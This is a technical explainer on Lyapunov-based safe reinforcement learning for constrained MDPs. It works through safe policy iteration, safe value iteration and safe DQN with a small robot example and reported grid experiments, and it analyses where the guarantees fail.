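In Chow and colleagues' grid problem, with 200 steps and a budget of 5, the limit would be 5/80,000, or 0.0000625, even for a baseline that caused no harm. If the baseline never took a certain action in some state, the optimal policy could take it there at most once in 16,000 visits. The second term can be even stricter. If some policy could stay on obstacles for a whole run, D̄ would equal T · D_max, and the assumption would require the baseline to match the optimal policy exactly.

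Satija and colleagues need the same expression for their own method, where it limits how far one update may move the policy. Many such updates can still add up to a large change. In Assumption 1, the expression limits the whole distance from the baseline to the optimum.

The assumption also implies something about the problem itself. The differences π\*(a|x) − πB(a|x) sum to zero over the actions, so their positive part adds up to TV(x) and their negative part to −TV(x). As a result, ε(x) is at most T · D_max · TV(x), which is half of ε\*(x). Under Assumption 1, the charges in a run therefore total at most half the unspent budget. By Lemma 1, the expected total of these charges is exactly the difference in harm between the two policies, so

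D\*(x₀) ≤ DπB(x₀) + ½ · (d₀ − DπB(x₀)).

If the baseline has any budget left, the optimal policy therefore has some left too. In the linear programme over visit frequencies, an optimal solution that leaves the budget constraint loose remains optimal when that constraint is removed, so in this case the budget does not affect the lowest achievable cost. If the baseline has no budget left, the assumption requires it to equal the optimal policy already.

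Theorem 1 thus applies only where the budget doesn't raise the lowest achievable cost or the baseline is already optimal. The robot's budget does raise it, since going fast everywhere would reduce the cost from 4.6 to 4.2. The only baseline that satisfies Assumption 1 for the robot is therefore the optimal policy itself.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that Assumption 1 is hard to check, because checking it requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown policy. Only the claim that the allowed set contains an optimal policy depends on this assumption; the safety guarantee holds for every Lyapunov function.

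### Dynamic programming inside the allowed set

Ordinary decision problems obey Bellman's principle of optimality: an agent can work backwards and choose the best action in each state given the values of the later ones. A CMDP does not in general, because the right choice at B depends on how much of the budget the robot uses at A. A fixed L removes this dependence by giving each state its own limit. Chow and colleagues define a safe Bellman operator that minimises over the allowed action probabilities only:

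T[V](x) = min over π in F_L(x) of Tπ,c[V](x).

This operator is monotone and a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to a single value function V\*. By Theorem 2, under Assumption 1 and with L = L_ε\*, V\*(x₀) is the optimal cost of the CMDP. The proof shows that V\*(x₀) is at least the optimal cost, because the policy that attains V\* is in the allowed set and therefore feasible, and at most the optimal cost, because the optimal policy is also in that set.

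The argument uses Assumption 1 only to ensure that the set contains an optimal policy, so any other L that ensures this would also work. With L = D\*, the robot may go fast at B up to half the time, so V\*(B) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. It may always go fast at A, so V\*(A) = 1 + 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.6, the optimal cost. Chow and colleagues call this the first result to connect the optimality of CMDPs with Bellman's principle. The connection is real, but the calculation needs an L that already specifies how to divide the budget, which is the difficult part of the problem.

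### Choosing ε without knowing the optimal policy

Mhamed and Gu propose to avoid ε in deterministic problems. They keep L = DπB and relax the limit at each state from L(x) to the larger of L(x) and d₀. They show that if L_ε\* admits an optimal policy, the relaxed set contains one too. But the relaxed set also contains unsafe policies, because the relaxed limit allows the full budget again at every state. For example, a corridor might have ten rooms, each with a shortcut through a state with a harm of 1. The budget is 1, and the baseline takes no shortcuts. Each shortcut meets the relaxed limit on its own, so the set includes a policy that takes all ten, with a total harm of 10.

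Chow and colleagues instead keep the Lyapunov conditions and give up the promise of an optimal policy. They look for the largest charge that these conditions permit, by solving a linear programme:

maximise Σₓ ε(x), subject to ε(x) ≥ 0 and Σₓ N(x) · ε(x) ≤ d₀ − DπB(x₀).

They reason that a larger ε allows more policies, which gives "a better chance of including the optimal policy". If the baseline is feasible, the programme has at least one admissible solution, ε = 0.

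One unit of charge at x uses up N(x) units of the unspent budget. The sum is therefore largest when the entire budget goes to the state that the baseline visits least, where

ε(x) = (d₀ − DπB(x₀)) / N(x),

and ε is zero everywhere else. This solution gives the agent freedom in the one state where it is least likely to matter. Suppose random slips take the baseline to some remote state once in a million runs and the unspent budget is 5. The charge there is five million. In every other state, the new policy may not raise the sum of the expected harm to come and this enormous charge weighted by the chance of incurring it, so almost nothing can change.

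If the baseline never visits some state, N(x) is zero there and the programme has no largest solution, because the charge at that state can grow without limit without using any of the budget. This is common, since a cautious baseline is likely to avoid whole regions, as the always-slow robot does by never entering H.

The case also shows that a larger ε does not always allow more policies. Suppose ε is 0.2 at A and B. With no charge at H, the robot may always go fast at A and may do so 40 per cent of the time at B. A charge of 9 at H raises L(H) from 1 to 10, so the hazard counts as ten times as harmful. The robot may then go fast only about 10 per cent of the time at A and 4 per cent at B. As the charge at H grows further, both limits go to zero and only the baseline policy remains.

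Chow and colleagues also give a second solution, for the case where ε has to be the same in every state. The best constant is the unspent budget divided by the expected length of a run under the baseline:

ε = (d₀ − DπB(x₀)) / E[length of run].

With a discount factor, the steps of an endless run have a total weight of 1/(1−γ), so the constant is (1−γ) times the unspent budget. If γ is 0.99 and the unspent budget is 5, each state gets 0.05. States that the baseline never visits are no longer a problem, because every run has a positive length. The neural-network version of the method estimates this constant form.

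With a discount, a constant ε adds the same amount to L in every state, so it cancels when two actions are compared. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) therefore replaces L in the constraint with the baseline's expected harm. Without a discount, L(x) is DπB(x) plus ε times the expected number of remaining steps, so an action that prolongs the run counts against the limit even if it is harmless.

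If the expected length is hard to compute, the maximum length T can replace it. This makes ε smaller, so it cannot make the policy unsafe. Satija and colleagues remark that such heuristics replace the linear programme but lose theoretical guarantees. Safety is still guaranteed as long as the agent knows DπB and the transition probabilities exactly, because a constant ε within the limit still yields a valid Lyapunov function.

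### The first update from always slow

The always-slow robot takes two steps per run, one at A and one at B, and has 0.4 of its budget unspent. The constant charge is therefore 0.4/2 = 0.2, and the Lyapunov function follows by working backwards:

- L(H) = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2
- L(B) = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2
- L(A) = 0.2 + L(B) = 0.4

At B, going fast leads to H half the time, which adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the left side of the constraint, while going slowly adds nothing. The limit is 0.2, so the robot may go fast at most one time in three. At A, going fast gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.4, which equals the limit, so the robot may always go fast. Going fast has the lower Q-value in both states, so the robot does it as often as the constraints allow. After a single update, its cost falls from 8 to 4.73 and its expected harm is 0.333.

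The table compares this with other ways to spend the same budget.

| Charge | ε(A) | ε(B) | ε(H) | Fast at A | Fast at B | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | never | never | 8 | 0 |
| All on A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | always | never | 5 | 0.2 |
| All on B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | never | 80% | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Constant, using the expected length 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | always | 33% | 4.73 | 0.333 |
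| Constant, using the maximum length 3 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 67% | 24% | 5.80 | 0.235 |
| Constant at A and B only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | always | 40% | 4.68 | 0.36 |
| From Lemma 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | always | 50% | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The constant charge leaves 0.067 of the budget unspent because part of the charge goes to H, where the robot has nothing to choose. Restricting the charge to the states that the baseline visits corrects some of this. Using the maximum length does much more harm, and the resulting policy is slightly worse than the best policy under the equal-share rule, which had a cost of 5.77.

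If the linear programme covers only A and B, every way to split 0.4 between them gives the same maximum, because the baseline visits each of them exactly once per run. The tied solutions include the optimal split, but also those with task costs of 7.2 and 5. The programme's objective does not include the task cost, which makes A the better place to use the budget. The best split gives A just enough for the robot to go fast there every time and leaves the rest to B.

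## Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

A single update from the always-slow baseline cuts the robot's cost from 8 to 4.73 but leaves 0.067 of the budget unused. Safe policy iteration (SPI) uses the improved policy as the next baseline, calculates how much of the budget that policy leaves unused, and updates again. Chow and colleagues call reusing the latest policy this way bootstrapping.

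### The algorithm

SPI starts from a feasible policy π₀. Each iteration k has three steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy πₖ. Two systems of linear equations give its expected task cost and its expected harm from every state.
2. Rebuild the Lyapunov function with πₖ as the baseline. The agent chooses an auxiliary cost εₖ ≥ 0 that fits within the unspent budget, and computes Lₖ(x), the expected total of d + εₖ from state x under πₖ.
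3. Improve the policy. In each state x, the agent chooses the action probabilities that minimise Σₐ π(a|x) · Qπₖ(x,a), subject to the Lyapunov constraint Σₐ π(a|x) · ( d(x) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · Lₖ(x′) ) ≤ Lₖ(x).

Step 3 solves a small linear programme for each state, and the solutions form the next policy, πₖ₊₁. Without step 2 and the constraint, the procedure would be ordinary policy iteration.

If the robot kept the first Lyapunov function and repeated only the evaluation and improvement steps, every policy would still be feasible, but the robot would gain nothing after its first update, because that function limits it to going fast at B at most a third of the time. Rebuilding the function turns the unused 0.067 of the budget into new slack.

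### Each policy is feasible and no worse than the last

Proposition 1 in the paper states that if πₖ is feasible, πₖ₊₁ is feasible too. Suppose πₖ is feasible. Its expected harm is then within the budget, so at least one auxiliary cost is admissible, namely zero, and step 2 yields a valid Lyapunov function Lₖ. The current policy πₖ satisfies the constraints for Lₖ, so the programmes in step 3 always have a solution. That solution satisfies the constraints in every state, and the safety proof for Lyapunov functions gives

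Dπₖ₊₁(x₀) ≤ Lₖ(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Since π₀ is feasible, so is every later policy. The argument holds for any admissible εₖ, even a badly chosen one.

The proposition also states that the expected task cost never rises in any state. Write Vₖ for the expected task cost of πₖ. The current policy is one of the candidates in step 3, so the minimiser does at least as well against Vₖ:

Tπₖ₊₁,c[Vₖ](x) ≤ Tπₖ,c[Vₖ](x) = Vₖ(x) for every x.

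As in ordinary policy iteration, monotonicity then implies that Vₖ₊₁(x) ≤ Vₖ(x) for every state x. Satija and colleagues prove the same kind of improvement for their method, which uses estimates of the harm already incurred.

The task cost cannot rise from any state, but the budget limits expected harm only from the start state. The robot's first update raises the expected harm starting at B from 0 to 0.167, and later updates raise it further. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a stricter problem, in which the expected harm still to come must stay under a limit after every history the agent can reach. The best policy may then need memory. In the paper's example, runs start in one of two states and both lead to a third, where the only rewarding action is harmful. The limit for one of the starting states is zero, so a policy without memory must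 always avoid the rewarding action, while a policy with memory can take it after the other start. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard in this setting, although a polynomial-time algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with memory that violates the limits only slightly. SPI searches only among policies without memory, which is enough for an ordinary CMDP.

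### What convergence requires

The expected costs converge because they never rise and cannot fall below zero. This does not guarantee that the policies converge or that the procedure ever stops. Ordinary policy iteration stops because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, but SPI uses randomized policies, of which there are infinitely many.

Two policies can have the same task cost but different expected harm, and so lead to different Lyapunov functions. The programme for ε can also have several solutions. SPI could therefore keep switching among policies with the same task cost.

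Chow and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, an extra term that makes the solution unique, to each optimisation. The programme for ε gets a strictly concave term, and the policy step gets a strictly convex one. They describe the purpose as mainly tie-breaking and suggest a small entropy term, which favours spreading the charge or the action probabilities evenly. In their proof, they argue that once the costs stop changing, the unique solutions for L and the policy stop changing too. This argument does not directly cover a run in which the costs keep falling by ever smaller amounts. A complete proof would at least have to show that small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the solutions.

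The regularisers don't affect feasibility because they leave the constraints unchanged, but an entropy term can break the improvement result. With an entropy weight of τ and |A| actions, the new policy may give up as much as τ · ln|A| per step in exchange for more randomness. Over a run of at most T steps, the task cost could rise by up to τ · T · ln|A|, which is negligible if τ is small enough. A penalty on the squared distance from the current policy would avoid this increase altogether, because keeping the current policy would incur no penalty.

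### The robot's later updates

After its first update, the robot goes fast every time at A and a third of the time at B. A run now includes one step at A, 0.8 steps at B and 0.333 at H on average, 2.133 in total. The constant charge is therefore 0.067/2.133 = 0.03125, and the new Lyapunov function is

- L(H) = 1 + 0.03125 = 1.03125
- L(B) = 0.03125 + ⅓ × 0.5 × 1.03125 = 0.203
- L(A) = 0.03125 + 0.8 × L(B) + 0.2 × L(H) = 0.4

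At B, going fast with probability q puts 0.5q × 1.03125 on the left side of the constraint, so q can rise to 13/33, or about 0.394. At A, the robot already goes fast every time, and it can continue to do so under the constraint.

| Policy | Charge ε used to reach it | Fast at A | Fast at B | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | never | never | 8 | 0 |
| After 1 update | 0.2 | always | 33.3% | 4.73 | 0.333 |
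| After 2 | 0.0313 | always | 39.4% | 4.68 | 0.358 |
| After 3 | 0.0197 | always | 43.3% | 4.65 | 0.373 |
| After 4 | 0.0124 | always | 45.7% | 4.63 | 0.383 |
| Limit | 0 | always | 50% | 4.6 | 0.4 |

From the second update on, the calculation reduces to one formula. If q is the current chance of going fast at B, the next is

q′ = q + 2ε/(1 + ε) = (2 + 7q)/11.

Each update therefore multiplies the distance to one half by 7/11. After twelve updates the cost is within 0.001 of the optimum, but it never reaches the optimum exactly. Each update uses only 4/11 of the remaining budget, because the charge at A is of no further use and the robot has no choice to make at H.

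The allowed set does not contain the optimal policy at any of these updates, because the limit at B is always below one half. The policies still converge to the optimum, so convergence does not require any single set to contain it.

### How the method can stall

The constant charge happens to work well for the robot. If the first update instead put the entire charge on B, the robot would go fast 80 per cent of the time at B and never at A, which would cost 7.2 and use the whole budget.

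In the next iteration nothing is left to distribute, so ε must be zero at A and B, and the Lyapunov function equals the policy's own expected harm, which is 0.4 at both states. Going fast at A would raise the expected harm there to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, which exceeds 0.4, so the robot must keep going slowly. At B it cannot go above 80 per cent. SPI has therefore stopped at a cost of 7.2, more than one and a half times the optimal 4.6.

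To escape the stalled policy, the robot would have to drive more cautiously at B and use the saved budget at A. The improvement result rules this out for every choice of ε. It guarantees that SPI never raises the expected cost from any state, and the expected cost from B is 4 − q, which is 3.2 under the stalled policy and 3.5 under the optimal one. Moving to the optimum would therefore raise the cost from B, although it would cut the cost from A by 2.6. Since SPI can never reduce q, it cannot reach the optimum once the robot goes fast at B more than half the time.

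An ordinary decision problem has no such conflict, because one policy is best from every state. In a CMDP the best policy can depend on where the run starts, as a two-state example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* shows. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an earlier example by Haviv, in which the constraint limits the long-run share of time spent in bad states to 0.125. From the start, the agent has an even chance of entering a part of the system where that share is 0.2 whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it can choose a part that pays $20 per step with a share of 0.1, or a safer part that pays $10. An agent that started at y would choose the $20 part, since its share is within the limit. An agent at the original start has to plan on the $10 part, because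 choosing the $20 part would give an average share of 0.15, which is over the limit.

Chong and colleagues show that the optimal policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit of 0.05, which is what remains after allowing for the other branch. Similarly, the robot's optimal policy goes fast half the time at B, which is optimal there for a remaining budget of 0.25. With a budget of 0.4 at B, the best choice would be to go fast 80 per cent of the time, as the stalled robot does. Its policy is optimal for a run that starts at B.

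How the agent distributes the unspent budget can therefore determine which policy SPI ends with. All the runs below start from the always-slow policy.

| Where the charge goes | Final policy | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every state, at every update | approaches always fast at A, half the time at B | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| All on B | never fast at A, 80% at B | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| All on A, then all on B | always fast at A, half the time at B | 4.6 | 0.4 |
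| All on A, then all on H | always fast at A, never at B | 5 | 0.2 |

In the last two runs, the first update gives a policy that always goes fast at A and never at B, which leaves half the budget, 0.2, unspent. This policy visits B in 80 per cent of episodes and H in 20 per cent. If the programme covers only A and B, it now puts the charge at B, where the unspent budget allows a larger charge than at A, and the second update reaches the optimum. If the programme also covers H, it puts a charge of 1 there. The hazard then counts as twice as harmful and B gets no charge, so the policy does not change and SPI stops with half the budget still unspent.

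A regulariser makes the choice unique but does not ensure that it is good. With a small entropy term, the first charge would split evenly between A and B, giving a cost of 4.68 after one update. This is a good result for the robot, but the entropy term does not depend on the task cost.

Chow and colleagues say their algorithms "do not have optimality guarantees", but report that they often return a near-optimal policy. They expect bootstrapping to help because, by Theorem 1, the allowed set contains an optimal policy once the baseline is close enough to one. However, the theorem applies to the charge ε\*, not the charge that SPI computes, and in problems like the robot's its closeness assumption holds only if the baseline is already optimal. Mhamed and Gu also say that convergence to the optimum is subject to strict restrictions.

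The paper's appendix bounds how far the final policy can be from optimal. As printed, the bound subtracts the initial policy's cost from the largest possible total cost, which makes sense only if a higher total is better. For costs, the corresponding bound is the initial policy's cost minus the total improvement that a lemma guarantees across the updates. The guaranteed improvement in each update is an estimate from the old policy's Q-values minus an error term that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. For the robot's first update, the estimate is 3.33 and the error term is about 17, so the lemma guarantees no improvement, although the cost falls by 3.27. A simpler check is to solve the problem without the budget, which gives an optimal cost of 4.2. The policy after two updates has a cost of 4.68, so it is at most 0.48 from the best feasible policy.

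### Safe value iteration

Ordinary value iteration does not evaluate policies. It starts from any guess at the Q-values and repeatedly replaces it with this step's cost plus the expected value of the best action at the next state. Safe value iteration (SVI) does the same, but takes the minimum only over the action probabilities that the current Lyapunov function allows:

Qₖ₊₁(x,a) = c(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · min over π in F_Lₖ(x′) of Σₐ′ π(a′|x′) · Qₖ(x′,a′).

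The minimising probabilities for Qₖ define a policy πₖ, which becomes the baseline for the next Lyapunov function. The first Lyapunov function has ε = 0, so it is the expected harm of the initial feasible policy. SVI does not have to evaluate each policy's task cost, but it still has to compute each policy's expected harm, because an L built on a rough estimate might not be a Lyapunov function.

Every policy that SVI produces is feasible, by the same proof as for SPI. The proof uses only the Lyapunov constraints, so it holds even if the Q-values are wrong.

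The improvement result does not carry over to SVI, because Qₖ is generally not the cost of any policy the agent has followed. Suppose the robot starts with a policy that always goes fast at A and never at B, at a cost of 5, and with Q-values of zero everywhere, so that all actions tie. The constraints allow going slowly at A, and if the robot breaks the tie that way, its cost rises to 8. Chow and colleagues describe the baseline in both algorithms as the best feasible policy so far, but SVI as written uses the latest policy, which may be worse.

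The paper claims in Proposition 2 that SVI converges. The proof shows that the effect of the initial guess vanishes, because every run eventually ends. After enough iterations, the estimate at the starting state equals the cost of a run that follows the latest policy for one step, the one before it for the next step, and so on backwards. The proof doesn't show whether the estimates converge while the Lyapunov function L keeps changing. They do converge if L stays fixed, because the safe Bellman operator is then a contraction.

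### The grid planning experiment

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on a grid of 25 by 25 cells with known transition probabilities. The agent starts in a corner and must reach a destination placed at random on the opposite side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 1,000. With probability 5 per cent, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. The budget is again an average of five steps on obstacles in a run of at most 200 steps. The share of cells with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

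The comparison included the Lagrangian method, the linear programme over visit frequencies (the "dual" programme) and the two surrogates that impose cruder conditions on each state. Each surrogate had a policy-iteration and a value-iteration version. Chow and colleagues also computed the policy with the highest return regardless of harm and the policy with the least harm. Every method started from the least harmful policy.

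| Method | Within the budget? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| SPI | at all densities | good at all densities |
| SVI | at all densities | near-optimal with few obstacles, worse as density grows |
| Four surrogate algorithms | yes | close to the initial policy |
| Lagrangian | violations as density grows | near-optimal in most settings |

Because the transition probabilities were known, the proofs already guaranteed that SPI and SVI would satisfy the constraint. The returns are more informative, because no theorem predicts them. The surrogates barely improved on a policy that has no incentive to reach the destination, which is consistent with how strict they are. SPI's returns were consistently good, which suggests that stalls as bad as the robot's were not typical on these grids.

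The paper does not specify which form of ε the planning runs used. They probably did not use the solution that puts all of ε on the least visited state, because that would have left SPI little room to improve.

Chow and colleagues attribute SVI's decline at high obstacle densities to numerical instability, without further analysis. The lack of an improvement guarantee may also contribute. With more obstacles, the allowed actions depend more on L, and SVI rebuilds L around policies derived from estimates of the task cost that have not yet converged.

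Because the experiment tests planning, nobody has to execute the intermediate policies, so their safety has no practical effect. It would matter if the agent had to collect its own data, as neural-network agents do in the paper's later tests on the same kind of grid.

### Computational cost

For planning with a known model, the main reason to prefer SPI or SVI to the dual programme is speed. The dual programme always finds an optimal policy, but Chow and colleagues estimate that it takes about |X|³|A|³ operations, where |X| is the number of states. One iteration of SPI solves |X| programmes with |A| variables each, which takes about |X||A|³ operations, plus about T|X|² to evaluate the policy. SVI updates the Q-values instead of evaluating the policy, and the update takes about |X|²|A|² operations.

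The comparison then depends on the number of iterations. Chow and colleagues cite worst-case counts proportional to T for SVI and to |X||A| · T · log T for SPI. On the 25 by 25 grid, the SPI count would be more than two million. This count comes from an analysis of ordinary policy iteration, so it does not show that SPI stops exactly. The robot's run with a constant charge never stops exactly.

In the worst case, the number of iterations that ordinary policy iteration needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye (2026) show this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, using problems with no randomness and at most two actions per state. SPI has the same worst case, because a problem without any harm is also a CMDP, and there SPI with ε = 0 reduces to ordinary policy iteration. However, the construction needs a discount factor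 extremely close to 1, and Zhong and Ye note that earlier work established polynomial bounds for a fixed discount factor.

In practice, SPI and SVI needed few iterations. Chow and colleagues timed the methods on a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, where the dual programme has about 14,400 variables. SPI converged in 60 iterations and SVI in around 200, and both took about 25 seconds per iteration to improve the policy in all states. The dual programme took over 9,500 seconds.

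| Method | Iterations | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| SPI | 60 | 1,500 seconds (25 minutes) |
| SVI | about 200 | 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) |
| Dual programme | – | over 9,500 seconds (2 hours 38 minutes) |

The totals for SPI and SVI are the product of the two reported figures, and would be somewhat higher if the 25 seconds exclude the time spent evaluating the policy and constructing L. On these totals, SPI was about six times as fast as the dual programme, and SVI was about twice as fast.

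A better implementation could probably widen the gap. Chow and colleagues solved the small programmes with a general-purpose solver, which took about 7 milliseconds per state. With four actions and one Lyapunov constraint, the best solution is either a single action or a mixture of two, so there are ten candidates to check. The programmes are also independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

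## Safe Q-learning with neural networks

For problems with too many states to list or unknown transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues adapted SVI into safe DQN (SDQN) and SPI into safe policy improvement (SDPI), which use neural networks and learn from experience. The agent still chooses from a short list of actions and solves a small optimisation problem in each state. But the numbers in that problem are now estimates, so the safety proof no longer applies directly. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* describes the evidence for these versions as empirical.

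### Three networks and an estimated ε

Ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer and repeatedly trains the network on random batches from it, using the same targets as tabular Q-learning. SDQN trains three networks on a shared replay buffer, each with its own target.

| Network | What it predicts after action a in state x | Target for a recorded step from x to x′ |
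|---|---|---|
| Q | task cost | c(x,a) + average Q at x′ under the restricted greedy policy |
| Q_D | constraint cost | d(x) + average Q_D at x′ under the baseline |
| Q_T | number of steps left in the run | 1 + average Q_T at x′ under the baseline |

The baseline is the latest policy, πₖ. Steps recorded under older policies are still usable because each target depends only on the recorded step and on what the relevant policy would do at x′.

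The agent then estimates the constant auxiliary cost as the unspent budget divided by the expected length of a run, using the networks' predictions at the start state:

ε = (d₀ − Σₐ πₖ(a|x₀) · Q_D(x₀,a)) / Σₐ πₖ(a|x₀) · Q_T(x₀,a).

A charge of ε per step adds up to ε times the number of remaining steps, so the L-value of an action, its expected total of harm and charge, is

Q_L(x,a) = Q_D(x,a) + ε · Q_T(x,a).

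### The restricted greedy step

Where DQN would take the action with the lowest Q-value, SDQN chooses the action probabilities that

minimise Σₐ π(a|x) · Q(x,a), subject to Σₐ (π(a|x) − πₖ(a|x)) · Q_L(x,a) ≤ ε.

This is the Lyapunov constraint written relative to the baseline. Q_L already averages over the possible next states, so the constraint does not contain the transition probabilities and the agent can apply it without a model.

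For the always-slow robot, perfectly trained networks would give these values:

| State and action | Q_D | Q_T | Q_L with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A, fast | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B, slow | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B, fast | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Going fast raises the L-value by 0.2 at A and by 0.6 at B, and the limit is 0.2 in both states. The robot may therefore go fast all the time at A and a third of the time at B, as in the first update of SPI.

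### Distillation into a policy network

The restricted step gives the action probabilities for one state at a time. With a few hundred states, the agent could store them all in a table, but with images there are too many states. Recomputing the probabilities when needed would require the agent to keep every earlier set of networks, because they depend on the baseline πₖ, which came from a restricted step relative to πₖ₋₁, and so on back to the start.

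Chow and colleagues instead use policy distillation, which trains a separate network to reproduce the computed probabilities. The agent solves the restricted problem for a batch of states and adjusts the policy network to reduce the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between its outputs and the solutions. For two distributions P and R with average M, this divergence is

½ Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σₐ R(a) · ln(R(a)/M(a)).

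It is zero if P and R are identical and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). The agent executes the distilled network as its policy and later uses it as the baseline for the next restricted step.

SDPI uses the same Q_D, Q_T, ε and distillation, but the training target for its task-cost network Q averages over the actions of the current policy πₖ, so the network evaluates that policy, as in SPI. Chow and colleagues expect SDPI to behave like SPI if all the approximation errors are small, keeping every policy safe and never increasing the task cost.

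They also suggest a partial update, (1−α)πₖ + απ′, where π′ solves the restricted problem and α is between 0 and 1. Because the constraints are linear, the mixture satisfies them whenever πₖ and π′ do. A small α scales down any increase in harm that the networks failed to predict.

### A closed form for the action probabilities

Solving a linear programme for every state in every batch is slow when there are many actions. The paper's appendix therefore adds an entropy term, τ · Σₐ π(a|x) · ln π(a|x), to the objective. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the Lyapunov constraint, the minimising probabilities have a closed form:

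π_λ(a|x) ∝ exp( −(Q(x,a) + λ · Q_L(x,a)) / τ ).

It remains to find λ. Substituting π_λ back into the problem leaves a function of λ alone, which the agent has to maximise:

g(λ) = −τ · ln Σₐ exp( −(Q(x,a) + λ · Q_L(x,a)) / τ ) − λ · ( Σₐ πₖ(a|x) · Q_L(x,a) + ε ).

The derivative of the first term is the average of Q_L under π_λ. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

Σₐ π_λ(a|x) · Q_L(x,a) − Σₐ πₖ(a|x) · Q_L(x,a) − ε = 0.

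The expected L-value under the new policy must exceed that under the baseline by exactly ε, so the new policy uses all the slack available at x. If this difference is less than ε at λ = 0, the constraint does not bind and λ stays at zero. Otherwise, a binary search finds λ, because the difference falls as λ rises, with slope −1/τ times the variance of Q_L under π_λ.

The appendix mistakenly prints this condition with plus signs throughout. With a non-negative ε, the condition then requires three non-negative terms to sum to zero, which is possible only if every term is zero. A polynomial equation derived there from the condition has the same error, so an implementer who copied either one would generally find no valid multiplier.

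At the robot's state B, the task costs are 4 for slow and 3 for fast. With τ = 0.1, the solution is λ ≈ 1.78, which gives a one-third chance of going fast. The expected L-value is then 0.4 under the new policy and 0.2 under the baseline, and 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, as required.

The entropy term has a side benefit. Every action keeps some probability, so the agent explores, and the constraint takes this exploration into account.

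### How errors add up over a run

Let L(x) = Σₐ πₖ(a|x) · Q_L(x,a) be the estimated Lyapunov function, with L = 0 at the terminal state. The formula for ε makes L(x₀) equal to d₀ whatever the networks predict. Let π be the policy that the agent actually executes, and let δ(x) be the amount by which it misses the true Lyapunov inequality at x:

δ(x) = d(x) + Σₐ π(a|x) Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) − L(x).

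A positive δ(x) is a violation and a negative one is slack, so the slack formula from the safety proof becomes

Dπ(x₀) = d₀ + Σₓ (expected visits to x under π) × δ(x).

If δ(x) is at most δ in every state, the expected harm exceeds the budget by at most δ times the expected length of a run. Over 200 steps, an error of 0.05 per state can therefore raise the expected harm to 10 above a budget of 5. The excess can actually reach this bound. Suppose the baseline is harmless and all runs last 200 steps, so that ε = 5/200 = 0.025. A policy that hits an obstacle with probability 0.075 at every step passes the check if the networks estimate that probability as 0.025. It then hits 15 obstacles per run on average. To keep the excess within a tenth of the budget, δ would have to be at most 0.0025.

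The bound starts again from d₀ for every new policy, so errors accumulate over the steps of a run but not from one update to the next. This holds only while the restricted problem has a solution. If the networks predict that the baseline is over budget, ε is negative and the constraint requires a lower L-value than the baseline's in every state. If the baseline already takes the action with the lowest L-value in some state, no policy can satisfy the constraint there. The pseudo-code for SDQN takes a feasible initial policy as input and does not specify what to do in this case.

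The error δ(x) has two parts:

δ(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · e(x,a) + v(x).

Here e(x,a) = d(x) + ε + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) − Q_L(x,a) is the amount by which the networks' L-value falls short of its expected target. The other term, v(x) = Σₐ (π(a|x) − πₖ(a|x)) · Q_L(x,a) − ε, is the amount by which the executed policy violates the estimated constraint, mainly because of distillation.

### Why a small training loss is not enough

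Training reduces the average squared error over the buffer, but the bound depends on the largest error in any state. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms (2013)* describes the same gap in classical results on approximate value and policy iteration. Those results assume a limit on the maximum error, while function approximation usually controls a weighted average. Converting between the two introduces a "concentrability coefficient", which here measures how much more often the new policy takes some action than that action appears in the buffer.

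Suppose one in 1,000 recorded steps is a risky kind of move, and the networks underestimate its L-value by 1 but are exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is then only 0.001. If the new policy makes this move in one step out of 20, the average error per step is 0.05, and the expected harm over 200 steps is again 10 higher than predicted. The underestimate also makes the restricted step more likely to allow the move.

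The Bellman error, the gap between a prediction and its target, can be small in every state even when a prediction is badly wrong. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that this error is only weakly related to the distance from the true value, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation cancel. For example, a network that underestimates harm by 0.05 for every remaining step is off by 10 at the start of a 200-step run, yet its Bellman error is 0.05 in each state.

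They also show that with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. This can happen right after the robot's first update. The new baseline goes fast at B a third of the time, but the buffer contains only slow runs. For any h, the network fits every recorded step perfectly if it assigns harm h to going fast at B and h/3 to going slowly at A. The true value is h = 0.5, but h = 0 also gives zero training loss.

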